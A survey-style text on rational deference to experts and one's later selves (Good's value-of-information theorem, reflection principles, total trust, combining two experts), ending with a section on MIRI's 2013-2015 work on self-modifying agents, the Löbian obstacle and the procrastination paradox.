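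The general proof is short. For each act a and each possible piece of evidence Ei, let V(a, Ei) be the sum, over all possible states of the world, of the utility of a in that state multiplied by P0(state and Ei). The two options are then worth:

- deciding now: the maximum over a of [the sum over i of V(a, Ei)]
- deciding later: the sum over i of [the maximum over a of V(a, Ei)].

The expected value of waiting for the evidence can't be smaller than that of acting now, because someone who waits can still choose the same act whatever she learns. It is larger unless the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. If the umbrella cost only $1, the agent would take it on either forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing to her. The forecast can help her only if the umbrella costs between $2 and $6.

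Torsell lists several people who reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in an unpublished note that Skyrms found in 1986, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave a proof in 1954. Good also considered the objection that Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has, not evidence she could collect. He replied that consulting the evidence one already has is itself an observation, and is usually free.

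Good's theorem applies only to evidence that is "free" in a demanding sense. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false as Good stated it and examines what the proof presupposes. The proof assumes, among other things, that looking at something doesn't change it. A cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may make it collapse, so the theorem doesn't imply that she should look.

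The theorem is more robust than the expectation form when the possible evidence doesn't form a partition. In Zollman and Dorst's example, an agent will learn that a coin landed heads if it did, but she won't learn that it landed tails if it did. She violates the expectation form, but she loses nothing by letting her later self bet, because that self will know if the coin landed heads and will otherwise do what she would have done anyway.

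The economist John Geanakoplos proved a general result of this kind in 1989. Waiting is never worse on average if the agent's evidence meets three conditions. The evidence must be true. In any situation she can't rule out, she must have evidence at least as strong as her actual evidence. Any two pieces of evidence she might receive must be incompatible, or one must entail the other.

However, Weatherson (2026) shows in *Deference and Infinite Frames* that more evidence isn't always better under these conditions. Suppose a gamble pays $3, $9 or −$6 in three equally likely cases, and the agent may decline it. With no evidence she accepts, and expects $2. A weak experiment would give her no information in the first case, rule out the first case in the second, and identify the third. She would then accept in the first two cases, and her expected gain would be $4. A stronger experiment would identify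 the second and third cases, but in the first case it would rule out only the second. There she would still fear losing $6 and decline a gamble that would have paid $3, so her expected gain would be only $3. If her evidence had formed a partition, she would have noticed that she hadn't learned she was in the third case, and so ruled it out.

### Why reflection rules out self-doubt

An expert is modest if it is not certain that its own credences are the expert's. The agent with the coin will be modest if it lands tails. Her credence in heads will then be 0.5, but she will think there is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads and her credence is therefore 1. A later self can also be modest while knowing exactly how confident she is, if the "expert" is whatever credences her evidence supports and she isn't sure that she has judged the evidence correctly.

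Dorst argues in *Evidence* that rational people must sometimes have doubts of this second kind. Two colleagues look at a picture of two spoons. One is fairly confident that the top spoon is longer, then learns that her colleague, who has the same evidence, is not. If she had been certain that the evidence supported her confidence, she would conclude that her colleague had misread it, and she would learn nothing about the spoons from the disagreement. Most philosophers think the disagreement should make her at least somewhat less confident. It can do so only if she was already unsure what the evidence supported.

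The reflection principle doesn't allow for such doubts. Let ρ be a complete set of credences that the later self might have, and let M be the claim that her credences are exactly ρ. If she will be modest, ρ(M) is less than 1. Suppose it is 0.7. Then:

- reflection requires P0(M | P1 = ρ) = ρ(M) = 0.7
- probability theory requires P0(M | P1 = ρ) = P0(M | M) = 1.

Nobody can satisfy both, so nobody can reflect a later self while thinking that she might be modest.

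This proof uses the version of the principle that conditions on all of the later credences together. The usual version conditions on the credence in one claim at a time, and Gaifman found a modest expert who satisfies it. In his example, three equally likely possibilities are arranged in a circle, and the expert divides its credence equally between the true possibility and the next one round. If 2 or 3 is true, its credence in "1 or 2" is 1/2, which is also the probability of "1 or 2" given that 2 or 3 is true. The same holds for every other claim about the possibilities. But the expert fails the version used in the proof, because someone who conditions on all the credences it has in possibility 2 must be certain of 2, while the expert gives 2 only 1/2.

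Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, proves that the two versions differ only for circles of this kind, with three or more possibilities and exactly half the credence on the true one. Adding an irrelevant coin toss removes the exception. If the expert also thinks an independent coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, then in possibility 2 its credence in "1, or 2 with heads" is 1/4, and so is its credence in "1, or 2 with tails". It has these credences only in possibility 2. Someone who defers one claim at a time must therefore give heads a credence of 1/4 conditional on possibility 2, and tails the same, but these two credences must sum to 1. It would be odd if an irrelevant coin changed whether an expert deserved deference, so Gallow seems right to treat the two versions as equivalent for philosophical purposes.

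### New Reflection

Ned Hall and David Lewis proposed a repair in 1994 for deference to objective chance, and Elga later defended it for rational credences. New Reflection requires that

P0(A | P1 = ρ) = ρ(A | P1 = ρ).

If one supposes that an expert's credences are ρ, one should adopt the credences the expert would have after learning the same thing. The supposition adds information that a modest expert lacks, so one should share that information before deferring. This reasoning resembles Elga's advice about gurus. It also removes the contradiction, because both sides now equal 1 when A is the proposition that the expert's credences are ρ.

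The principle is too weak, because it concerns only what the expert would think after receiving this information. The expert's actual, uninformed credences could be almost anything. Dorst and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possibilities, say rain and no rain. Suppose the agent's credence in rain is now 0.5. Her later credence in rain will be 0.2 if it is going to rain and 0.8 if it isn't, but she won't know which credence she has. If she found out, she could infer the weather with certainty. Her present self can make the same inference on the supposition that the later credence is 0.2, so New Reflection holds. The expectation form holds too, as it did for the prankster's victim.

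Like the victim, she would be foolish to delegate. Given the earlier costs, her later self will leave the umbrella at home when it rains and take it when it doesn't. The expected cost is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $3 = $6.50, compared with $3 if she decides now.

### Total trust

A stronger principle must require the expert's actual credences to follow the truth. Dorst first replaced exact credences with thresholds. Supposing that the expert's credence in A is at least t, one's own credence in A should be at least t. Work on logical inductors, which assign credences to mathematical sentences, uses a similar threshold condition.

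Thresholds help because learning an expert's exact credence in a claim can be evidence against that claim. Suppose one member of a panel, Imani, is certain that she is the expert, while a second member thinks the expert is equally likely to be Imani or herself. If the second member learns that the expert's credence in "Imani is the expert" is exactly 0.5, she can conclude that the expert isn't Imani. If she learns only that the credence is at least 0.5, the expert could still be either of them, so her own credence stays at 0.5 and meets the threshold.

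Dorst extended the threshold principle to conditional credences and proved that it guarantees good delegated decisions if all the possible experts start from the same credences and differ only in their evidence. He conjectured that it does so even without these restrictions. Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample by computer search. A gamble pays $29, −$3 or −$13 in three possible cases. Someone with credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in these cases expects to lose 26 cents by accepting. She satisfies the extended principle towards an expert who might have any of three sets of credences, but the gamble's expected value is at least 30 cents under each set, so the expert is certain to accept a gamble that she would refuse.

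The remedy is to apply the threshold to estimates of quantities as well as to credences in claims. Write E0(X) for the present estimate of a quantity X, meaning its expected value, and E1(X) for the expert's estimate. Total trust requires that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E0(X | E1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Since X can be any quantity, including the negative of another one, the rule also implies that, on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at most t, one's own estimate is at most t. The person in the counterexample violates the rule, because she is certain that the expert values the gamble at 30 cents or more but values it at minus 26 cents herself.

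An agent can have total trust in a modest later self. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, and her later credence will be 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. As before, she won't know which of these credences she has. Her later self gives the true possibility a credence of 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.8 if it isn't, so either way she will be closer to the truth than she is now. She will take the umbrella if it is going to rain and leave it if it isn't.

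| Later self | Credence in rain if it rains | Credence in rain if it doesn't | Expected later credence | Expected cost if the agent decides now | Expected cost if the later self decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | $3.00 | $6.50 |
| Reliable but modest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | $3.00 | $1.50 |

The expectation form is not sufficient for rational delegation, because it holds in the prankster's case, where the later self ruins every decision. Once a later self may be modest, it isn't necessary either, because it fails for a modest self who improves decisions.

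### Decisions, sure losses and accuracy

Dorst and colleagues proved that, if there are finitely many possibilities, a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she would prefer to use the expert's credences rather than her own for every decision. Total trust is necessary for this preference because, if it fails, there is some quantity X and some number t such that her estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is less than t. If the expert then had to choose for her between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just below t, she would expect X to be worth less than the fixed sum in the cases where the expert would choose X. She would therefore prefer to take the fixed sum herself.

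For the other direction, take a choice between two options, and let X be the amount by which the second would turn out better than the first. The expert chooses the second only if its estimate of X is at least 0. Under total trust, one's own estimate of X in those cases is also at least 0, so letting the expert switch from the first option to the second does no harm on average. The proof for larger sets of options takes more work.

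Goldstein's bookmaker can still take 5 cents in every case from the agent whose later credence averages 0.55, but to do so he has to vary his price. His last trade is to sell her a rain ticket at her later price, which is 90 cents if it is going to rain and 20 cents if it isn't. Dorst and colleagues proved that a bookmaker whose offers are the same in every case can force a person into a sure loss if and only if she doesn't totally trust her later self. They are inclined to think that losses from varying offers don't show irrationality, though they say the question needs more discussion. That seems right in this case, because the agent could infer from a price of 90 cents that it was going to rain.

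Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if, by that measure, everyone expects her own present estimate to be more accurate than any other fixed number. Practical trust implies this expectation about the expert, since choosing an estimate that someone will score for accuracy is itself a decision.

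The converse depends on the word "every", because a single measure of accuracy is not enough. Suppose a person has credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in three possibilities. The expert's credences will be 0.9, 0.1 and 0 if either of the first two is true, and will match hers if the third is. Measured by squared error, she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is about every claim. But if she supposes that the expert's credence in the first possibility is at least 0.9, her own credence in it is only 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the expert could pay 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first possibility is true, it would buy the ticket only in cases where she would value it at 80 cents on learning of the purchase. Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to allow many measures of accuracy. Philosophers who think squared error is the only correct measure have to give up the equivalence.

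*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler proof using a measure from Jason Konek that scores all of an expert's estimates together. The expert makes an error whenever it would accept a gamble that in fact loses money, or would reject one that doesn't. The measure adds up these errors, weighted by the sums at stake. Inaccuracy is then a total of bad betting decisions, which makes the link between accuracy and good delegated decisions much less surprising.

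The result depends on the restriction to finitely many possibilities. In one of Weatherson's examples, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the later self learns only that it took at least n. The agent totally trusts this self. But from a certain infinite list of bets with ever larger prizes, the later self can always choose one that pays nothing, although each bet has a positive expected payoff beforehand. In another example, payoffs are bounded and delegation never hurts on average, but total trust fails because of a possibility with probability 0. Weatherson grants that models with unbounded payoffs may not be useful, so these cases do little to weaken the result for ordinary decisions.

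### Which experts a person can trust

Dorst and colleagues also worked out what an expert's credences have to be like. They impose two conditions:

1. Each set of credences that the expert might have must be an average of the credences it would become on learning that it was the expert's, and the other sets that it leaves open.
2. The person's own credences must be an average of the sets that the expert might have.

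The reliable later self meets the first condition. If it is going to rain, her credence in rain will be 0.9. It would rise to 1 if she learned that it was 0.9, and the only other credence she might have is 0.2, so 0.9 lies between 0.2 and 1. The misleading self doesn't meet the condition. Her credence of 0.2 would rise to 1 if she learned what it was, and the alternative is 0.8, so 0.2 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1. Dorst and colleagues compare the two ingredients to a person's first hunch and her respect for those who might have judged better, and their condition lets her give either one any weight.

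The second condition is van Fraassen's general reflection, applied to complete sets of credences. It therefore still holds for modest experts, unlike the expectation form. It also explains why trust can depend on what one already knows. If the agent's present credence in rain were 0.95, both of her possible later credences, 0.9 and 0.2, would be too low. She would accept a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, since she would expect to gain 45 cents, but her later self would refuse it with either credence.

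*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) gives an example of three scientists in a room, each 80% confident that she is the most accurate of the three and 10% confident in each of the others. A visitor can't reflect the most accurate scientist, because she isn't certain that she is the most accurate. He can totally trust her if his credences are a weighted average of the three scientists' credences, which here means only that he gives each scientist at least a 10% chance of being the most accurate.

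Some later selves fail these tests for reasons unrelated to their accuracy on any single question. To be worth total trust, an expert who is certain of something must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. Skyrms and Huttegger treated reflection as the mark of a genuine learning experience. Dorst and colleagues propose total trust instead, which allows a person to learn something without gaining perfect knowledge of her own mind.

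### Trust on a single question

Total trust covers every quantity, but people seldom trust anyone that broadly. Dorst and colleagues point out that we may defer to our future selves about how busy we will be next month but not about how much we should work today. They define a local version, in which the threshold condition applies in both directions but only to quantities that depend on the answer to a given question.

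Local trust is weaker than reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose a forecaster always announces one of four figures, and the agent, whose credence in rain is 0.4, thinks the forecaster tends to be overconfident.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Agent's credence in rain, given the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
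| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

If she hears 75%, she will move to 70%, so she doesn't reflect the forecaster. But if she supposes only that the forecast is at least 75%, her credence in rain is (0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.70)/0.30 = 0.75, which meets the threshold. The forecaster also passes at the other thresholds.

The agent would therefore let the forecaster decide whether to accept a bet on rain, even one designed to exploit the forecaster's overconfidence. One such bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so it is worth accepting only if the probability of rain is above 72%. The agent would refuse it now, but the forecaster will accept it if the forecast is 75% or 100%. The agent expects to lose $2 if the forecast is 75% and to win $28 if it is 100%, so delegating is worth 0.25 × (−2) + 0.05 × 28 = $0.90. Hearing the forecast and then deciding for herself would be worth $1.40, because she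 would accept only at 100%. An agent who reflects the forecaster would gain nothing by deciding for herself, because she would adopt the forecast as her own credence.

The trust has to stay local. If the bet were called off unless the forecast was 75%, the forecaster would accept it and the agent would expect to lose, as she did with the timid later self.

A person locally trusts an estimate of a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall, exactly when she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. The equivalence between total trust and preferring an expert's decisions is less settled. Dorst and colleagues say that preferring an expert's decisions on a question implies total trust on that question, and they conjecture that total trust also implies the preference.

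### Imprecise credences

Good's theorem also assumes precise credences. Molinari represents a vaguer opinion by a set of probability functions, and counts a person as holding a judgement only if it holds under every function in the set. Someone with such an opinion may be willing to pay to avoid free evidence.

The philosopher Roger White devised the standard example. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true. You know nothing about A, so the functions in your set give it every probability between 0 and 1. Jack paints over both sides of the coin, then writes "A" on one side and "not A" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. Before he tosses it, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. If the "A" side lands up, the coin landed heads if and only if A is true, so your credence in heads becomes as vague as your credence in A. The same happens if the "not A" side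 lands up. You know in advance that looking at the coin will leave you with no definite opinion about heads, an effect known as dilation.

Suppose that you can bet on heads, winning $100 or losing $90. Before the toss the bet is worth $5 to you. Afterwards it has positive expected value according to some functions in your set and negative expected value according to others. A popular rule for imprecise credences permits an option unless some other option is better according to every function, so you may then either accept or refuse the bet. A natural extension of the rule to sequences of choices permits you to pay a small sum to bet without looking. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have made the problem less serious by showing that one such extension always permits you to accept free evidence as well.

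A simple version of reflection does worse because it requires you to adopt now whatever range of credences you foresee having. Your credence in heads would have to be completely vague before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair. Molinari replaces this version with two forms of total trust. You favour a gamble if every credence function in your set gives it a positive expected payoff. Under the strong form, you favour any gamble now on the supposition that you will favour it later. Under the weak form, on the same supposition, you merely don't favour taking the opposite side.

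Molinari proved that a person who will update on the true member of a partition always satisfies the strong form. If a piece of evidence would make her favour a gamble, she already favours a version of it that is void unless that evidence turns up. These versions add up to the gamble restricted to the cases where she will favour it, and she favours that too, because she favours any sum of gambles she favours. The strong form also holds for Jack's coin. You will favour neither side of the bet on heads, so the principle places no limit on what you think of that bet now.

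This is a weaker kind of trust than power of attorney. Molinari shows that when you choose between two options, you can safely keep one as a default and switch to the other if your later self definitely prefers it. With Jack's coin, the default would be to bet, and your later self would never overrule it. But if you leave the choice entirely to her, she may refuse the bet, which is how Good's theorem fails. Whether similar principles give useful results for choices among more than two options is still open.

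### Deferring to two experts

You may want to defer to more than one source, such as your later self and a forecaster. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, defined an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so that you would adopt her opinion if she revealed it. If one expert knows everything the other knows, you can follow the better informed one. This is why a later self who has forgotten nothing takes precedence over an earlier one. Deferring to both experts is difficult when each may know something the other doesn't.

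Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines two reliable forecasters, Al and Bert. Gallow proves that you can't follow all of three seemingly reasonable rules while your credences obey the probability axioms, unless you are certain that the two will agree. The rules are to adopt Al's forecast if you hear only his, to adopt Bert's if you hear only his, and to take a weighted average if you hear both and they differ.

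The plain average shows why. Let a and b be the two forecasts. If you hear only a, your credence must be a. It must also equal your expectation of (a + b)/2 given a, so your expectation of b given a has to be a. By the same reasoning, your expectation of a given b has to be b. It follows that E0(ab) equals both E0(a²) and E0(b²), and therefore

E0[(a − b)²] = E0(a²) − 2E0(ab) + E0(b²) = 0.

The expected squared difference is zero only if you are certain that the forecasts will be the same. Unequal weights lead to the same conclusion. *Serving two epistemic masters* (2024) extends the result to a larger class of methods for combining opinions and explores ways to avoid it, such as trusting each expert imperfectly.

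Weatherson reports a more general result by Snow Zhang. If the experts have only finitely many possible credences, you can't defer to each of them and always end up strictly between them when they disagree, however you choose the point in between. The reason is easiest to see if you also adopt their shared credence whenever they agree. Suppose the highest credence that either of them might have in a disagreement is Al's. Given that Al has this credence, Bert's is the same or lower, so yours is on average lower than Al's, which means you aren't deferring to Al.

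Weatherson (2026) uses the fact that an infinite set of possible credences need not have a highest member to construct a case in which you can defer to each of two experts. Let X, Y and Z be three independent quantities, each following the standard bell curve, and let the claim in question be that their sum is positive. One expert knows X and the other knows X + Y. A fair coin decided which expert is which, and you don't know how it landed. Each expert knows more than you do, so you defer to either one alone. If you hear both, their credences give you some evidence about who knows more, but never enough to make you certain, so your credence always falls strictly between theirs.

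Gallow's result does not apply to this case because the weights depend on the experts' credences. Suppose Al's credence is 0.75 and Bert's is 0.90. By Weatherson's formula, the probability that Bert is better informed is about 0.86, so your credence should be about 0.88. If Bert's credence were between 0.25 and 0.75, Al would more likely be the better informed. In this model, the expert whose credence is further from 1/2 gets more weight, because an expert who knows more usually has a credence further from 1/2.

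## Agents that must trust proofs made by their successors, 2013 to 2015

The tests for trusting an expert assume that one can list the credences the expert might have. This is a problem if the expert is a much better reasoner, because anyone who could work out all its conclusions in advance would not need it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran into this problem while studying artificial agents that rewrite their own programs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve of building successors very similar to themselves, a property they called tiling because each agent repeats the pattern of the last.

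### Approving a successor without predicting it

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate the difficulty. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win. Similarly, an agent designing a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do in each situation. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than oneself. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares it to planning a drive to a new city without planning every step one will take there.

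Standard decision theory does not allow for this. An agent facing a series of choices is supposed to find the best final choice in every possible situation, then the best choice before that, and so on back to the present. An agent that could do this would already know everything its successor was going to do. Good's proof that free evidence is worth having makes a similar assumption, because the person with the umbrella calculates in advance what she will do after each forecast.

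Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on formal proofs, because a proof can establish something about every action a successor might take without listing the actions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple design for such an agent. The agent has a default action, which may be to do nothing, and a search program that looks for something better. It doesn't trust the search program, so each proposal must come with a proof that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

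Suppose the search program proposes installing a successor that has the same design but a better search program. Write T for the agent's theory, meaning the axioms and rules it uses in proofs, and T′ for the successor's theory. The agent could justify the change as follows:

1. Installing the successor would be at least as good as the agent's own default, even if the successor only ever took its default action.
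2. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its default action or take another action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as it would by always taking its default, and installing it is at least as good as the agent's own default.

Step 1 is an assumption about the agent's circumstances, and the agent can establish step 2 by reading the successor's program. Step 3 requires the agent to trust the successor, because it can't check proofs the successor hasn't found yet. The agent must be able to infer S from "T′ proves S" for every sentence S that might matter. This is a counterpart of the reflection principle for a later credence of 1, since the agent must be certain of S on the supposition that the successor will be certain of it.

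### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out the obvious choice of letting the successor use the agent's own theory, so that T′ is T. For any consistent theory T strong enough to reason about its own proofs, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Logicians can construct L so that T proves it equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S", and reason within T:

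1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then S".
2. T can also verify its own proof of L, so T proves that T proves L.
3. From these two results, T proves S.
4. By the assumption, S is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves L, then S. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L without supposing anything.
6. Since T can verify that proof, it can use step 5 to conclude S.

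An agent that trusts T on every sentence can therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, so its proofs no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent would prove every action to be at least as good as its successor's default, which would make the default the worst action.

The agent can't avoid this by trusting T on only a few sentences, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. If T doesn't prove a sentence S, it also can't prove "if T proves S, then S is true." So the agent could trust a successor's proofs in T only when it could already prove the same conclusions itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

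In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement S, the machine can't conclude that S is true until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it knows exactly how the assistant works.

Weaver also rules out a more modest kind of self-trust, in which whenever T proves that, for each number n, it can prove some claim about n, it also proves the claim for all numbers at once. One such claim is that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If n doesn't encode such a proof, T can establish this by a finite calculation. If n does, T is inconsistent and can prove anything, including the claim about n. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that it can prove every instance of the claim.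 With this self-trust, T would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few properties of provability, and many theories of knowledge and belief assume that knowledge or belief has the same properties. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like L. In some of these logics, assuming that an agent never believes a contradiction is enough to cause the inconsistency. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. The difficulty therefore extends beyond machines that check proofs, though it depends on how strongly an agent endorses its own beliefs.

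### Successors that use other theories

The simplest workaround gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 includes the principle that whatever T6 proves is true, which step 3 requires. After seven rewrites, the latest successor uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting higher in the sequence only delays this. The workaround also defeats the purpose of improvement, since each successor can prove less than the agent that built it.

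Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two ways to avoid the descent. Weaver reports that both allow an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's theory falls below a fixed level of strength.

One approach, Marcello's waterfall, gives every agent in the sequence a slightly different theory. Each agent can trust proofs in the next agent's theory but not in its own, so it can never approve of staying as it is. *Vingean Reflection*, an account of a MIRI summer workshop, describes a resulting "AI suicide problem". An agent with strict safety requirements can't prove that it will remain safe, so it wants to shut itself down. The waterfall lets it build a trusted successor instead, but it will want to replace itself every time it examines its own program.

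The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. Fallenstein proposed adding a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and a restricted principle of trust: if k is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. An agent may act only if it proves that the world will be safe for k steps, starting with its own action.

Suppose a parent acts at step 1 and its successor at step 2. The successor will act only if it proves that steps 2 to k + 1 are safe. The parent may trust that result only with k − 1 in place of k, so it concludes that steps 2 to k are safe. If it has also checked step 1, it has shown that steps 1 to k are safe, which is what it needed. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so the sequence of successors never has to end.

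The restricted principle does not lead to a contradiction. When k is 0 it has no effect, so the theory is as reliable as it was without the principle. If everything the theory proves is true when k is 4, then the principle is true when k is 5, and so is everything that follows from it. By induction, every theorem is true for every value of k. An agent that proves the world will be safe for k steps has therefore shown that it will be safe for any number of steps.

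According to the workshop account, such an agent trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals. The agent can rely on the copy's later decisions but not on the copy's answer to the decision the agent faces now. Yudkowsky objected that the construction lets an agent trust its future self only because that self exists at a later time. This seems a smaller drawback than the waterfall's, since time passes anyway.

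Weaver thought both constructions had "a nonstandard flavor", probably unavoidably, and offered another based on assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver's theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no principle that whatever is assertible is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't make it inconsistent. Weaver also changed the rule for action so that if S would permit an action, "S is assertible" permits it too. The machine can then act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

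A successor that will act independently is harder to trust, because the original agent has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. When an agent reasons about its successor's proof, it can conclude only that what the successor proved is assertible. The agent's standard for action must therefore allow one more layer of "it is assertible that" than its successor's standard. In an endless line of agents, the number of layers would have to fall by one each time, but natural numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver represents these numbers by symbols with no definite values, which is consistent because any one proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver also suggests a simpler alternative in which the successor looks for proofs but doesn't act.

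### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky also described a way in which agents that trust their successors can go wrong. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its successor will use the same program and face the same choice at the next step. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, the agent reasons as follows:

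1. If I wait, my successor will either press the button or wait.
2. It will wait only if it has proved that someone will press the button anyway.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. Either way, someone will press the button, so I may wait.

The successor reasons in the same way, and so does every agent after it. All of them wait, and nobody ever presses the button.

Formally, pressing the button has a value of 1 and is the default action. Waiting has the value of whatever the successor does. Given the trust from step 3, the agent can prove that waiting has a value of at least 1, so a proposal to wait passes its test.

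The argument assumes that the agent is indifferent to delay and has no deadline. If each step of delay halved the value of pressing the button, waiting would be worth at most half as much as pressing it now, so an agent that reasoned correctly would press it immediately. If all the agents knew which step was the last, the agent at that step would have no successor to rely on and would press the button itself. Most real tasks have a deadline or lose value with delay, so the paradox is more a warning about principles of trust than a forecast of how machines will behave.

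An agent that trusts its own theory completely is inconsistent, so it can justify anything, including waiting. The waterfall shows that the paradox can also arise without inconsistency. Its theories are consistent, yet the workshop account reports that its agents still put the task off forever. This creates no contradiction because "someone will press the button at some step" doesn't say which step. A waterfall theory can prove this sentence and also prove, for each step separately, that nobody presses the button then. Deriving a contradiction would require a single proof covering all the infinitely many steps. The sentence is still false, so the theory is consistent but unsound, meaning that it proves something false.

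An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this problem. It can't prove that waiting is good enough, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any principle that lets agents trust their successors more freely could bring the paradox back.

MIRI describes the task as walking a narrow line between the two problems. If an agent trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning, and the successor reasons in the same way, the theory has to guarantee its own reliability, which no consistent theory can do. In the waterfall, each theory relies on the next, so none guarantees itself, but the chain never reaches an agent that has done the work. The descending theories avoid both faults because the trust eventually rests on ZFC, which the agents accept without further proof,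 but the sequence of theories eventually ends.

Parametric polymorphism also avoids both faults. All its theorems are true, so if nobody will ever press the button, no agent can prove that somebody will. The attempted proof fails because of the restriction on trust. To infer from its successor's proof that someone will press the button, an agent needs k to be greater than 0. It can't rule out that k is 0, so it can't justify waiting on those grounds.

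Fallenstein found another solution in 2013, an endless sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next about a limited class of claims. These are claims that something a computer could check is true at every step, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by step t", for every t. Knowing that a theory is consistent is enough to trust it on such claims. Suppose a theory proved this claim about the AI, but the AI was going to destroy the world at step 12. A finite calculation would show this, so the theory could prove it too and would contradict itself. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, because no finite number of steps without a press could refute it.

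Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can take the required form if the agent gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose the agent wants to prove that a rewrite is at least as good as the default. If the rewrite is actually worse, and the total weight of all future rewards is finite, then after enough steps the remaining rewards are too small to make up the shortfall, so a finite calculation could show that the claim is false. An agent that discounts in this way can justify an unlimited series of rewrites, as long as a computer can calculate the utilities and weights.

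### What remained open in 2015

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made Vingean reflection one of six topics in MIRI's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein then reviewed the work on it in a report, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). They argued that a useful model must let an agent reason abstractly about its successors. Expected utility maximization didn't do this, and formal proof did it at least as well as any other existing model. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but hoped the results would carry over to more realistic reasoners.

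There is a stronger case for carrying over the procrastination paradox than the obstacle. The button argument requires only that agents trust their successors' conclusions enough to leave a task to them, and Fallenstein had already found the same fault in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs. The obstacle depends on requiring certainty, and a person who thinks her own mathematical arguments are usually right doesn't have to prove that they always are.

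The results applied directly to the Gödel machine, a well-known proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself when it proves that rewriting is better than leaving itself alone. Fallenstein and Soares found that it can't approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory, because it can't prove that theory consistent. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is better than doing nothing. If it does nothing, it remains a Gödel machine, and it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, which would let it approve any plan, including, by luck, the best possible one.

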